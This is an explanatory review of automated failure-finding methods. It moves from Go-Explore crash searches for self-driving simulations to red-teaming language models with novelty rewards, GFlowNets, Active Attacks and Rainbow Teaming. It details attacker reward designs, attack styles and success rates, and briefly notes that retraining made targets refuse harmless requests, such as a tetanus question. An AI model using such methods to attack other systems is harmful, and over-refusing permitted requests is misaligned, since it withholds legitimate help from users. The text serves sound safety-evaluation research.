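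In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) developed the approach further for text adventures such as Zork. Their agent keeps its five best runs and an archive of states. A language model studies these runs and gives each important state two values, the score the agent has reached from there and the score it might reach if it got past whatever stopped it. If several good runs all fail at the same troll, for instance, the room before the troll may be worth returning to despite its low score. The agent then makes up to three attempts from the chosen state and compares them to work out which actions helped. It can learn this way that picking up a sword is useful even though the game gives no points for it.

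Over ten games, the agent did better than earlier language-model agents. It roughly matched the best reinforcement learning methods with 100 to 800 times fewer steps. The strongest of those methods combined Go-Explore with a curiosity bonus.

The agent still needs the games' scores to decide which runs are best. If every run scored zero, as in a search that has not yet found a failure, the agent could not rank runs by score and would have to rely on the language model's guesses about which states were promising.

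## Finding simulated car crashes without a distance score

Ecoffet and colleagues built Go-Explore to score points in games, but it can also search for failures. Koren and Kochenderfer used it in 2020 to make a simulated self-driving car hit a pedestrian. They ran the search with and without a score for near misses, so their experiment shows fairly directly what an evaluator loses without one. The simulator could always detect a crash, so the target failure was defined even when near misses went unscored.

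### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, or AST, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail in simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing, and Koren and Kochenderfer used the same kind of scene.

At each time step, the searcher chooses six numbers. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the street, and the other four add errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The searcher does not control the car, which follows a simple driving rule. The car keeps to its lane at about 25 miles per hour and ignores pedestrians who are not in the street. It treats a pedestrian in the street as a vehicle ahead, which makes it brake hard.

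Koren (2021) notes in *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* that a searcher with this much control can nearly always force a crash. A crash in which a pedestrian sprints under the wheels while the sensors fail reveals little about the car, so AST looks for the crash that needs the least unusual behavior from the pedestrian and the sensors. Even so, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that AST tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly.

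### A reward that favors ordinary behavior

The reward at each step depends on what has happened:

- **Crash:** 0
- **End of the run with no crash:** −α − β × d
- **Any other step:** −c(a)

Here α is a large fixed penalty, d is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and β sets how much that distance counts. The term c(a) measures how unusual the searcher's action a is. If c(a) is the negative logarithm of the action's probability, adding up these terms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the crash with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

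The AST Toolbox's *Tutorial*, the guide to a software package for running such tests, uses a simpler stand-in:

c(a) = √(a₁²/σ₁² + a₂²/σ₂² + … + a₆²/σ₆²)

Each σ is the typical size of that number. The tutorial sets σ to 0.1 for the pedestrian's acceleration across the street, so an acceleration of 0.2 reduces the reward by 2 if the other five numbers are zero. Repeating this for 50 steps reduces the total reward by 100. The table shows the total rewards when α is 100,000, as in the tutorial, and the distance term is switched off.

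| Run | Cost of actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian, accurate sensors, no crash | 0 | −100,000 |
| Unusual actions, no crash | 100 | −100,100 |
| Unusual actions, crash | 100 | −100 |

Once a searcher has seen a crash, the reward strongly favors causing another. Until then, it sees only runs like the first two, which both include the full penalty and differ only in the amount deducted for their actions. It learns that ordinary behavior, which the car handles well, scores better. The reward is therefore deceptive as well as sparse. It teaches the searcher to avoid the unusual actions that a crash requires, whereas a reward that was always zero would leave it roughly where it started.

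The usual remedy is the distance term, which, according to the tutorial, makes crashes easier to find by teaching the pedestrian in early trials to finish closer to the car. Even here it is a rough guide, because it uses the distance at the end of the run, and a car that misses the pedestrian by a few centimeters may be far away by then. The more common choice is the miss distance, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define as the point of closest approach.

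### Three methods with and without the distance score

Koren and Kochenderfer compared three search methods. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of action sequences, estimates the value of each new branch by completing the run from there, and spends more time on branches that did well. The third method was the first phase of Go-Explore.

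They tested all three methods in one scenario with the distance score and two without it, one lasting 50 time steps and the other 100. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| Scenario | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| With distance score | Crash | Crash | Crash, with the worst reward |
| Without it, 50 steps | No crash | Crash | Crash |
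| Without it, 100 steps | No crash | No crash | Crash |

Go-Explore was the worst choice when the evaluator had a good score for near misses, but it was the only method that always worked without one. This is probably because its first phase explores without training a network, so its results depend less on whether the score is helpful or misleading.

Tree search had some of the same protection. It keeps trying new branches, and in a short run some completions end in a crash by luck. Doubling the number of steps squares the number of possible action sequences, so a lucky crash is much less likely in the longer scenario.

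The budget in these tests was small. In the AST Toolbox, the batch size appears to count simulation steps, since a batch of 5,000 produced 80 runs. If the same is true here, each method had about 50,000 steps, enough for 1,000 full runs of 50 steps or 500 full runs of 100 steps. Tree search may therefore have failed in the longer scenario partly because it had half as many runs.

The failure of deep reinforcement learning may also be partly due to the limited budget. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, later ran it on similar crossings, where it usually took about 45,000 steps to find a crash. The reward formula they give has no distance term, but the toolbox they used adds one by default, so it is unclear whether those runs used a distance score. Either way, a search that fails in 50,000 steps might succeed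 in 500,000. The Go-Explore experiment shows that, without a distance score, Go-Explore can find crashes sooner than the other methods, but not that the others would never find them.

### Cells made from the searcher's own actions

The Atari cells came from the screen, so they distinguished one part of the game from another. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a method that would also work with simulators whose internal state is hidden, so they indexed each cell by the time step and the action at that step, with the action's numbers rounded.

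If rounding leaves three levels for each of the six numbers, there are 3⁶ = 729 cells per time step and 36,450 over a run of 50 steps. Giving every sequence of actions its own cell would take about 10¹⁴³ cells, far more than any search could fill.

This index is crude because two runs share a cell if their latest actions match, even if the pedestrian is in the middle of the street in one and still on the sidewalk in the other. The archive has no measure of which run is closer to a crash. But it gives unusual actions their own cells at every time step, however badly they score, so a reward that favors ordinary behavior can't remove them. The search can also continue from a stored 40-step run instead of repeating those steps. These two properties probably explain why the method got past the deceptive reward.

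The result is encouraging for evaluators who can't say what a near miss looks like, because nobody had to decide which street positions were promising. But it doesn't show that such a crude index can find very rare failures. Tree search also found a crash in the 50-step scenario within perhaps 1,000 runs, so crashes there can't have been extremely hard to reach.

### Making a crash more likely after finding it

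The first crash a search finds may depend on a very unlikely series of movements and sensor errors. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore added a second phase to find a more likely crash. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm, which Go-Explore used on Atari to cope with randomness. Randomness isn't a concern in the crash search because the searcher's actions fully determine what happens.

The known crash is the demonstration. The network still varies its actions during training, so it can leave the original route if it finds a better one.

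The order of the two phases matters. The preference for likely actions is harmful while no run crashes, because nothing else distinguishes one run from another. When training starts just before a crash, many runs crash, and the preference separates plausible crashes from implausible ones. Koren and Kochenderfer found that the second phase also improved crashes from the other search methods. In a later thesis, Koren claims only that it often can.

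Koren and colleagues (2021) used this division of work to save time on simulators that need a lot of compute. They found a crash in a simplified simulator that needs less compute, then used it as the starting example for the backward algorithm in a more realistic one. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a crash when the network used in the realistic simulator is newly initialized.

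| Difference between the simulators | Realistic simulator only | Cheap simulator first | Then realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 25,600 | 19,760 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 57,200 | 13,320 |
| No filter for sensor noise | 44,800 | 112,000 | 18,600 |
| Much simpler perception system | 135,000 | 100,000 | 6,330 |

The total number of steps rose in three of the four cases, so the method saves time only if the faster simulator is much faster. In a fifth test, on NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a crash after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. The initial search in the faster simulator took 265,450 steps.

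Reusing the network from the low-compute simulator often reduced the work further, in one case to 2,750 steps. But in other trials, the reused network found no crash where a new one did. Koren and colleagues suggest that its actions had sometimes become too fixed for it to explore. They also warn that some failures may exist only in the realistic simulator, and a search that starts from crashes found in the low-compute one could miss them.

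### Later searches with and without a score

Engineers who test cars and aircraft can often calculate a distance score from the safety rule instead of inventing one. Under one rule in the survey by Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A flight's *robustness* measures how far it stays from breaking such a rule, and it falls below zero if the flight breaks the rule. Engineers then search for flights with the lowest possible robustness.

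Much recent work still depends on such scores. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) has a language model propose the tests, but gives it the robustness of each earlier test and the moment when it was lowest. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a hand-built risk map to give dense guidance where rewards are sparse.

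*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) describes meta-planning, the closest recent successor to the crossing experiment. Meta-planning treats the search for a failure as route planning. Each point on the route is a complete test, made up of an environment and the path the system takes through it. The method moves between tests by making a small change to the environment, such as shifting an obstacle, and rerunning only the part of the simulation that the change affects. The destination is any test in which the system breaks its specification.

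Ordinary planning algorithms can search for failures using only a yes-or-no check to tell when they have found one. The rapidly exploring random tree, for example, picks a random target, finds the stored point nearest to it and extends the tree in that direction. It therefore needs a measure of how different two tests are, as novelty search does, but not of how close either is to a failure. Elimelech and colleagues say their approach can work without domain knowledge but can use it when available. In their experiments with an obstacle-avoiding car controlled by a neural network, it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

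Other methods replace the score with assumptions about where failures are. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) presents a method for agents that almost never fail. It spreads tests evenly but gives priority to the most difficult tasks. This kind of testing assumes that failures form connected regions, so a test far from all the passed tests is more likely to fail than one next to them.

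*DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to predict which starting conditions will make an agent fail, then searches for those with a high predicted risk. INDAGO, the earlier method it builds on, also started its searches from failures recorded during the agent's training. *DreamTest* found two problems with how researchers had evaluated such methods. The finished agent may no longer fail where its younger version did, and a search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again. Its tests therefore rerun every case on the final agent and count only new failures. The same precautions would make sense when using an early version of a language model to find candidate failures in a later one.

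### From a street crossing to a language model

The simulator in the crossing experiment had an exact crash detector, so every crash in the archive was real. A language model's judge is much less reliable. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), automatic checks flagged 312 candidate failures, but human validation confirmed only 19. A second phase that started from the other 293 would refine the judge's mistakes and might well make them more convincing.

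Some tests of language models avoid this problem by using questions with verifiable answers. *ProbeLLM* (2026) runs a tree search over such tests, favoring branches with high failure rates while still trying branches it has rarely visited. This method is better suited to finding factual errors than dangerous advice, for which there is usually no answer key. It also works best when failures are fairly common, because every branch has a measured failure rate of zero until the search finds a failure.

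Resets carry over better, because a tester who controls the conversation history can save a conversation as text and continue it from any point, which is all the return step requires. But repeating a prompt reproduces a failure only with that prompt's elicitation probability, whereas repeating the searcher's actions in the crossing simulator always reproduces the crash. The archive would need several samples per entry to distinguish a reliable prompt from one that worked by chance.

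The small action space is harder to replace. Rounding an acceleration from 0.21 to 0.2 barely changes what the pedestrian does, so neighboring actions can share a cell. Word pieces have no such order, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. An evaluator would have to group messages by some descriptor, such as topic or tactic, and choosing it requires a judgment about what matters, which Koren and Kochenderfer mostly avoided with their index. They also tested one car with a simple driving rule in one street scene, so their experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't estimate how often it works, even for driving.

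Researchers have adapted AST to language models. *ASTPrompter* (2024) trains a model to find prompts that lead to unsafe text and are likely as ordinary language. The preference for likely prompts serves the same purpose as the preference for an ordinary pedestrian, because people are more likely to write such prompts in normal use. However, the AST reward it builds on again includes a term for closeness to failure. The ASTRA-RL toolbox trains similar testers. Its documentation, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Robust AI & Reinforcement Learning*, lists the harm classifiers Llama-Guard 3 and Detoxify as ready-made scorers, which serve the same purpose as the crash detector.

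## Rewarding a red-team model for new prompts

Language models trained to attack other language models often settle on a few prompts that work. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tried to fix this with a curiosity bonus, which earlier researchers had used in the game Montezuma's Revenge.

Red-team models repeat themselves partly because a prompt gets the same harm score whether it is new or the attacker has used it a thousand times. An attacker trained only on this score asked the chatbot Dolly-v2-7B the same offensive question in seven of the nine published examples.

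### What the attacker earns for a prompt

The attacker reads a starting text z and writes a prompt x, and the target answers with y. The full reward has six terms:

R(y) + G(x) − β × log[π(x|z) / π₀(x|z)] − λ × log π(x|z) + B₁(x) + B₂(x)

Here π(x|z) is the probability that the attacker writes x after reading z, and π₀(x|z) is the same probability for the attacker before training.

- R(y) is the harm score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is toxic.
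- G(x) is a penalty of up to 1 for prompts that another classifier rates as gibberish. Only the experiments on chatbots used it.
- The term with β keeps prompts close to natural language. It penalizes the attacker for making a prompt much more probable than it was before training. Its average over many prompts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two models differ. The weight β was 0.001.
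- The term with λ is an entropy bonus, which pays more for less probable prompts. With λ at 0.01, a prompt that the attacker writes half the time earns 0.007, and a one-in-a-million prompt earns 0.14.
- B₁(x) and B₂(x) are the novelty rewards, which fall as x becomes more similar to earlier prompts. Each had a weight of 1.

The entropy bonus depends only on the attacker's current probabilities, so the attacker can keep earning it by choosing at random among a thousand old prompts. The novelty rewards instead depend on everything the attacker has written since training began.

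### Comparing prompts by wording and by meaning

B₁ is the negative of SelfBLEU, which measures how many of a prompt's short word sequences also occur in earlier prompts. If the attacker has already written "how do I bake a cake" and now writes "how do I bake bread", three of the new prompt's four word pairs are old, so the overlap for pairs is 75%. SelfBLEU combines the overlaps for sequences of several lengths.

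B₂ compares the meanings of prompts using embeddings. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. B₂ is the negative of a prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts. A question about what goes into a loaf would count as new under B₁ but much less so under B₂.

Both rewards compare prompts, but different prompts can get the same response. In the Dolly test, the responses also became more varied, even more than those from a rival method that rewarded varied responses directly. Hong and colleagues suspect the rival method did worse because it compared responses only within the current batch, so it could return to old ones.

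*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in B₂. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.1. It then writes 100 close paraphrases, all nearly 1 in similarity to each other. The average similarity for the next paraphrase is still only about 0.11 ((10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1) / 10,100), so the attacker can keep paraphrasing with almost no loss of reward.

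Their method compares each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbors, which raises the similarity in this example to nearly 1. Lehman and Stanley used a similar formula, with 15 neighbors, for robots in a maze. With this and other changes, variety in wording rose from 0.57 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the success rate stayed at 87%. Variety in meaning rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

### Experiments on small models

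In most of their 2024 experiments, Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In the first main experiment, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a movie review, and another copy of GPT-2 continued the text. In the others, the attacker took three sample instructions and generated a fourth for a chatbot, either GPT2-alpaca or Dolly-v2-7B. Each method generated 100,000 prompts for the review task and 40,000 for the chatbots. Hong and colleagues ran each main experiment three times with different random seeds.

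Novelty rewards made the prompts more varied on both the reviews and the chatbots. They also increased the share of toxic responses on the chatbots, but left it about the same on the reviews. Against two other models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, the attacker with novelty rewards found about 50,000 different prompts with harm scores above 0.9, out of 120,000. The other methods typically found around 500, although four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning against GPT-3.5 ranged from 11 to 8,395. In these counts, any two prompts that are not identical count as different, even if they differ by only one word.

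Simpler changes worked less well than the novelty rewards on the review task. Raising the attacker's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes its choice of words more random, gave much less variety than the novelty rewards did. A stronger language penalty gave more variety but fewer toxic responses, and no setting matched the novelty rewards on both. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but had no effect on variety in wording. Combining all three bonuses gave the most variety.

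These comparisons favored attackers trained on the novelty rewards, because the measures of variety were nearly the same as those rewards. Zhao and colleagues saw this effect when they tried comparing each prompt with the whole history again. Average distance in meaning, which that version rewards directly, went up, but their other measures of variety went down.

### The 196 flagged prompts for Llama 2

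Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot that Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic responses. Meta had reported 0% toxic responses on a fixed set of test prompts. The search found 196 prompts whose responses the same toxicity classifier flagged as toxic. They present this as evidence that training on human preferences had not made such models safe.

The examples in the main text don't support that conclusion. The classifier rated one Llama 2 response 94% likely to be toxic for telling the user that a language model cannot become a doctor. Others said that a child cannot do anything for a parent (85%) and that college football is not a real activity (51%). The fourth, which denied that a Chinese cook has a personal life (88%), might offend someone, but it reads as confused rather than hostile. The appendix adds ten more examples of the same kind, including a claim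 that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house (91%).

The target, Llama 2, had standing instructions to explain itself whenever a question made no sense, which probably contributed to these results. The attacker's questions were often slightly nonsensical, so the answers were full of blunt statements about what children or cats cannot do. These generalizations may resemble the hate speech without obvious slurs that the classifier had learned to detect.

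Some of the other 182 prompts may have exposed real failures. But the paper prints plainly offensive responses from Dolly, so it probably would have included some from Llama 2 if the search had found them.

If this search also produced 40,000 prompts, its 196 hits are about 0.5% of them. A judge that wrongly flags one in 200 harmless responses would produce about that many hits even if there were no real failures.

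In a pilot study, 16 people spent five minutes each trying to get toxic responses from Llama 2. None of their 100 prompts scored above 0.5, which Hong and colleagues considered a sign of the automated method's strength. But if 1 in 200 prompts gets flagged, a set of 100 will contain no flagged prompts 61% of the time. The participants also weren't trying to find mistakes in the classifier.

### How exploration collects a judge's mistakes

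A red-team model gets the same reward whether the target model really fails or the judge wrongly labels its response a failure. Without a novelty reward, the red-team model may find one such mistake and repeat it, which a person reading the results would soon notice. A novelty reward rewards it for moving on to different mistakes, so the results can look like a wide range of real failures.

Such mistakes can far outnumber the real failures. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 200 of the others. Among 40,000 responses there would be about four real failures and 200 false positives. Training could make the proportion worse, because false positives are more common and therefore easier to find and reinforce.

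The classifier used as the judge also made many mistakes on weaker targets. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 check 3,000 of Dolly's responses to prompts from each method. The classifier flagged 44.5% of the responses as toxic, but GPT-4 agreed on only 23.6% of the total. GPT-4's instructions counted anything that could make someone uncomfortable as toxic, so a narrow definition doesn't explain the difference. The paper gives the classifier's precision as 71%, but these figures imply 53%. Its scores correlated closely with those of two similar classifiers, though these may make the same mistakes.

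According to MIT CSAIL, the researchers next wanted to try a large language model as the judge. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The paper includes four refusals from Llama 2 that a hate-speech classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard, a language model trained to judge safety, scored the same refusals between 0.00 and 0.02. The refusals repeated words such as "torture" from the requests, which may have misled the hate-speech classifier.

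Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by changing the reward. Their attacker gets no extra reward once the average harm score passes a threshold, which reduces the incentive to find responses that the classifier overrates. A second classifier, not used in training, confirmed more of this attacker's successes than those of the earlier methods. This is fairly weak evidence, however, because the second classifier appears to have been built for Danish.

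### Novelty without a useful harm score

The 2024 experiments used a graded harm score from a classifier. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as dense but noisy, in contrast to a sparse reward. The target models also failed fairly often. Zhao and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded against GPT2-alpaca about once in 1,000 tries, so 40,000 prompts would include about 40 successes without any learning.

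Curiosity-driven red-teaming therefore mainly remedies a lack of variety. Some evidence suggests it can also help find failures in the first place, since two of the four ordinary runs against GPT-3.5 found almost none. But the attacker still had a graded score to follow in those runs.

Lee and colleagues tested the method under harder conditions, with Llama 2 as the target and Llama Guard as the judge. Even though they first trained the attacker on 3,003 known harmful prompts, it found no successful prompts during the training that followed, and none of the prompts they sampled from it afterwards scored above 0.2. Its prompts were highly varied, however, with an average distance in meaning of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for their own method, which succeeded.

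This probably happened because the harm score was close to zero almost everywhere, so novelty made up most of the reward. The attacker could then earn a good reward by writing new but harmless prompts. Hong and colleagues had warned that novelty rewards can dominate and that their weights may need adjusting for each target. Better weights might have helped, but an evaluator would need some successful attacks to choose them.

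### Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues trained their attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, it should write them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. An attacker trained to maximize reward would eventually write only the first.

The reward multiplies the harm score, raised to a power, by the prompt's probability as ordinary language. Lee and colleagues set the power to 10. Between two equally natural prompts, one with a harm score of 0.9 therefore gets about three times the weight of one with 0.8 and 1,000 times the weight of one with 0.45. Training reduces the following error for each prompt:

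[log Z + log π(x) − log R(x)]²

R(x) is now this combined reward, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The error is zero for every prompt when π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the desired proportion.

This worked less well on targets with safety training, probably because their harm scores gave a sparser reward. Only 12% of the attacker's prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which collects the high-scoring prompts from the first, returns the attacker to its earlier state and trains it to imitate them all equally. This raised the success rate to 85%. On Llama 2, the first stage collected 9,021 prompts, whereas curiosity-driven training had collected none. The first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two.

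The second stage can only search outward from successes found in the first. Zhao and colleagues criticize relying on known harmful prompts to get started as a chicken-and-egg problem. That head start was not enough by itself, though, since the curiosity-driven attacker also had it.

Kwon and colleagues found that the estimate of Z often made training unstable. They instead compare prompts in pairs, so Z cancels out and the attacker only has to match the ratio of the two rewards. Their judge also gave harm scores of around 0.2 to 0.3 to gibberish. When they trained on the harm score alone, the attackers started producing gibberish and found no successful attacks. Their final method gives no reward to a prompt whose least probable words are too unlikely in ordinary text.

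They then took 1,024 prompts from each trained attacker and grouped the successful ones by meaning. The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chatbot.

| Method | Successful prompts | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a few examples, no training | 2.5% | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

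The untrained attacker had only about 26 successes, but these included more distinct attacks than the roughly 376 found with novelty rewards. The test may be somewhat unfair to curiosity, which pushes an attacker away from its earlier finds, because it sampled only what the attacker wrote at the end of training. Hong and colleagues counted every prompt written during training. Even so, the novelty rewards clearly didn't produce an attacker that could write many kinds of successful prompt.

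GFlowNets don't always produce varied prompts either. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) reports high success rates in 12 experiments in Turkish and English, but the prompts remained very similar to one another.

### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop working

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, leave the attacker's reward formula alone and change the target instead. Their method works in rounds:

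1. Train the attacker against the current target and save the prompts that succeed.
2. Have the target write refusals to the saved prompts, and train it to give those refusals.
3. Return the attacker to its starting state, clear its store of recent prompts and begin the next round.

After the last round, they train a final attacker on the prompts from all rounds. This method lowers the reward for old prompts rather than raising it for new ones, as a novelty reward does. The similarity measure matters less here, because if the target learns to refuse a whole family of prompts, paraphrases stop earning a reward too. Resetting the attacker keeps it from continuing with a type of prompt that no longer works.

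Yun and colleagues' examples show that an attacker can appear varied while covering little. The example prompts from the attacker with novelty rewards were all about computer security, and those from the ordinary GFlowNet were all about finding out where someone lives. Both attackers still scored fairly well on average distance in meaning, so Yun and colleagues also compared prompts by type of harm. Examples from their own method covered six of the judge's 11 categories, and variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. Retraining the target added only 78 minutes to a run of 22.5 hours.

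They also tested whether a target trained to refuse one method's prompts could resist the other's. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Target | Active Attacks against a target trained on GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet against a target trained on Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.3% | 0.26% |

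*Active Attacks* (ICML 2026) describes the first row in its abstract as an improvement of more than 400 times. That ratio compares two attackers on two differently trained targets, and it is large mainly because the second figure is close to zero. The first figure also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs. But the same pattern appears for all four targets, which is good evidence that Active Attacks finds kinds of prompt that the ordinary GFlowNet misses.

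Retraining the target could create failures that the original never had. This doesn't seem to have been a major problem, because between 77% and 98% of the final attacker's prompts also worked on the original targets. Testers also need to be able to retrain the target, so outside testers who can only send it prompts can't use this method.

The method still depends on its judge, a later version of Llama Guard. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack is a question about how to treat tetanus, which the target answered sensibly by recommending an antitoxin. Step 2 would train the target to refuse that question. Yun and colleagues found that a retrained target did about as well as before on six general tests, but none of those tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

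## Rainbow Teaming and the grid of attack types

Yun and colleagues sorted their attackers' prompts by type of harm only after the search had ended, but the types can also be part of the search. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) made a grid of ten types of harm by ten styles of attack, then searched for the most effective prompt for each of the 100 cells. Their main aim was variety, so the method addresses the problem of searches that find failures but tend to keep finding the same ones.

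Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm from evolutionary computation. An elite is the best result found so far in its cell.

### MAP-Elites on a grid of four cells

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain the algorithm with a search for the fastest robot of each height and weight. The user chooses the score (speed) and the features (height and weight), and divides each feature into ranges. The search then runs as follows:

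1. Generate some random robots, measure them, and keep the fastest one in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its robot.
3. Measure the copy. Its height and weight determine which cell it belongs to.
4. Keep the copy if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the robot already there. Go back to step 2.

Here is an invented run on a grid with two heights and two weights.

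| New robot | Cell | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, random | Short, light | 2 | Fills an empty cell |
| B, random | Tall, heavy | 1 | Fills an empty cell |
| C, a copy of A with longer legs | Tall, light | 3 | Fills an empty cell |
| D, a copy of C with a bigger motor | Tall, heavy | 4 | Replaces B |
| E, a copy of D with shorter legs | Short, heavy | 0.5 | Fills an empty cell |

The best tall, heavy robot descends from a short, light one. A search that only changed B might have taken much longer to find it. Results that help a search reach a different cell are called *stepping stones*. Mouret and Clune cite an earlier experiment in which MAP-Elites found better results in each cell than a separate search for that cell did. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) suggest in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that this happens because the best results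 in different cells tend to have a lot in common.

Robot E is slow, but MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell was empty. So while cells are still empty, the algorithm works much like novelty search and doesn't need a useful score. Once a cell is filled, further progress there depends on the score.

Some cells may stay empty, either because no robot has that combination of features or because the search failed to find one, and the grid doesn't show which. Likewise, in red-teaming, a cell without a successful attack doesn't prove that the target is safe from that kind of attack.

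### How Rainbow Teaming fills its grid

The types of harm include fraud, self-harm and cybercrime. The styles of attack include role play, slang and emotional manipulation. The search starts with prompts that a language model writes from the category names, and each iteration then has five steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random.
2. Pick a different cell as the destination, favoring cells whose current prompts have low harm scores.
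3. Have a language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrite the prompt twice, once for the new type of harm and once for the new style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, send it to the target.
5. Have a judge, also Llama 2 70B, compare the target's response with the response to the prompt already in the destination cell. Keep the prompt whose response is more harmful.

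The judge sees the responses but not the prompts. Language models sometimes favor whichever answer comes first, so the judge compares each pair several times, in both orders, and the majority verdict decides the winner.

The harm scores in step 2 come from Llama Guard and affect only where the search goes next. At the published setting, a cell with a score of 0.2 should be about 1,100 times as likely to be the next destination as one with a score of 0.9.

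Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it makes the new prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues did this partly to avoid relying on a classifier, which could missort the prompts. Choosing the cell first also stops the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories. The drawback is that each prompt goes in the cell the rewriting model was asked to target, even if what it wrote doesn't fit there.

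### Success rates on the final archives

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times on each target model, with 2,000 iterations per run, then had GPT-4 classify the responses to the final 100 prompts. About 92% of the prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

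These figures describe the prompts left at the end of a run, not the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The paper gives batch sizes of both 16 and 32 prompts per iteration, so a full run produces between 32,000 and 64,000 prompts to end up with 100. Each of those 100 was chosen over hundreds of others written for the same cell.

The results also depend on the target's system prompt. In the main tests, the Llama 2 model had none. When Samvelyan and colleagues added Meta's original system prompt, which stresses safety, the attack success rate fell to 51% as judged by GPT-4 and 74% as judged by Llama Guard. Meta had since dropped that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

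To check the two classifiers, four of the paper's authors labeled the responses to 100 prompts from the Llama 2 archives, with and without the safety instructions. They judged 70% of the responses harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard.

| Pair of evaluators | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83% |
| A person and GPT-4 | 81% |
| A person and Llama Guard | 78% |
| GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 79% |

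The classifiers agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. That is a fairly low standard, because a person and GPT-4 would agree 56% of the time if they labeled 70% and 66% of the responses harmful at random, respectively. Still, the human labels suggest that most of these failures were real. The successful attacks on Llama 2 that Hong and colleagues reported were much less convincing, because the examples they printed looked like classifier mistakes.

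Automatic judges did worse on a grid of cyberattack tactics. They counted every prompt in the final archives as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the archives to train Llama 2 to refuse such prompts. The success rate of prompts from other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still succeeded 39% of the time. Testing a model on stored attacks can therefore greatly overstate how safe it is against a new search.

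### Do the stepping stones matter?

Rainbow Teaming assumes that small changes can turn a prompt that works for one type of harm into a prompt that works for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with two reduced versions of the method. One wrote every prompt from scratch and used the archive only to store the best prompts. The other rewrote stored prompts but never moved them to a different cell. The full method had a higher success rate than either, so both reusing prompts and moving them between cells seem to help.

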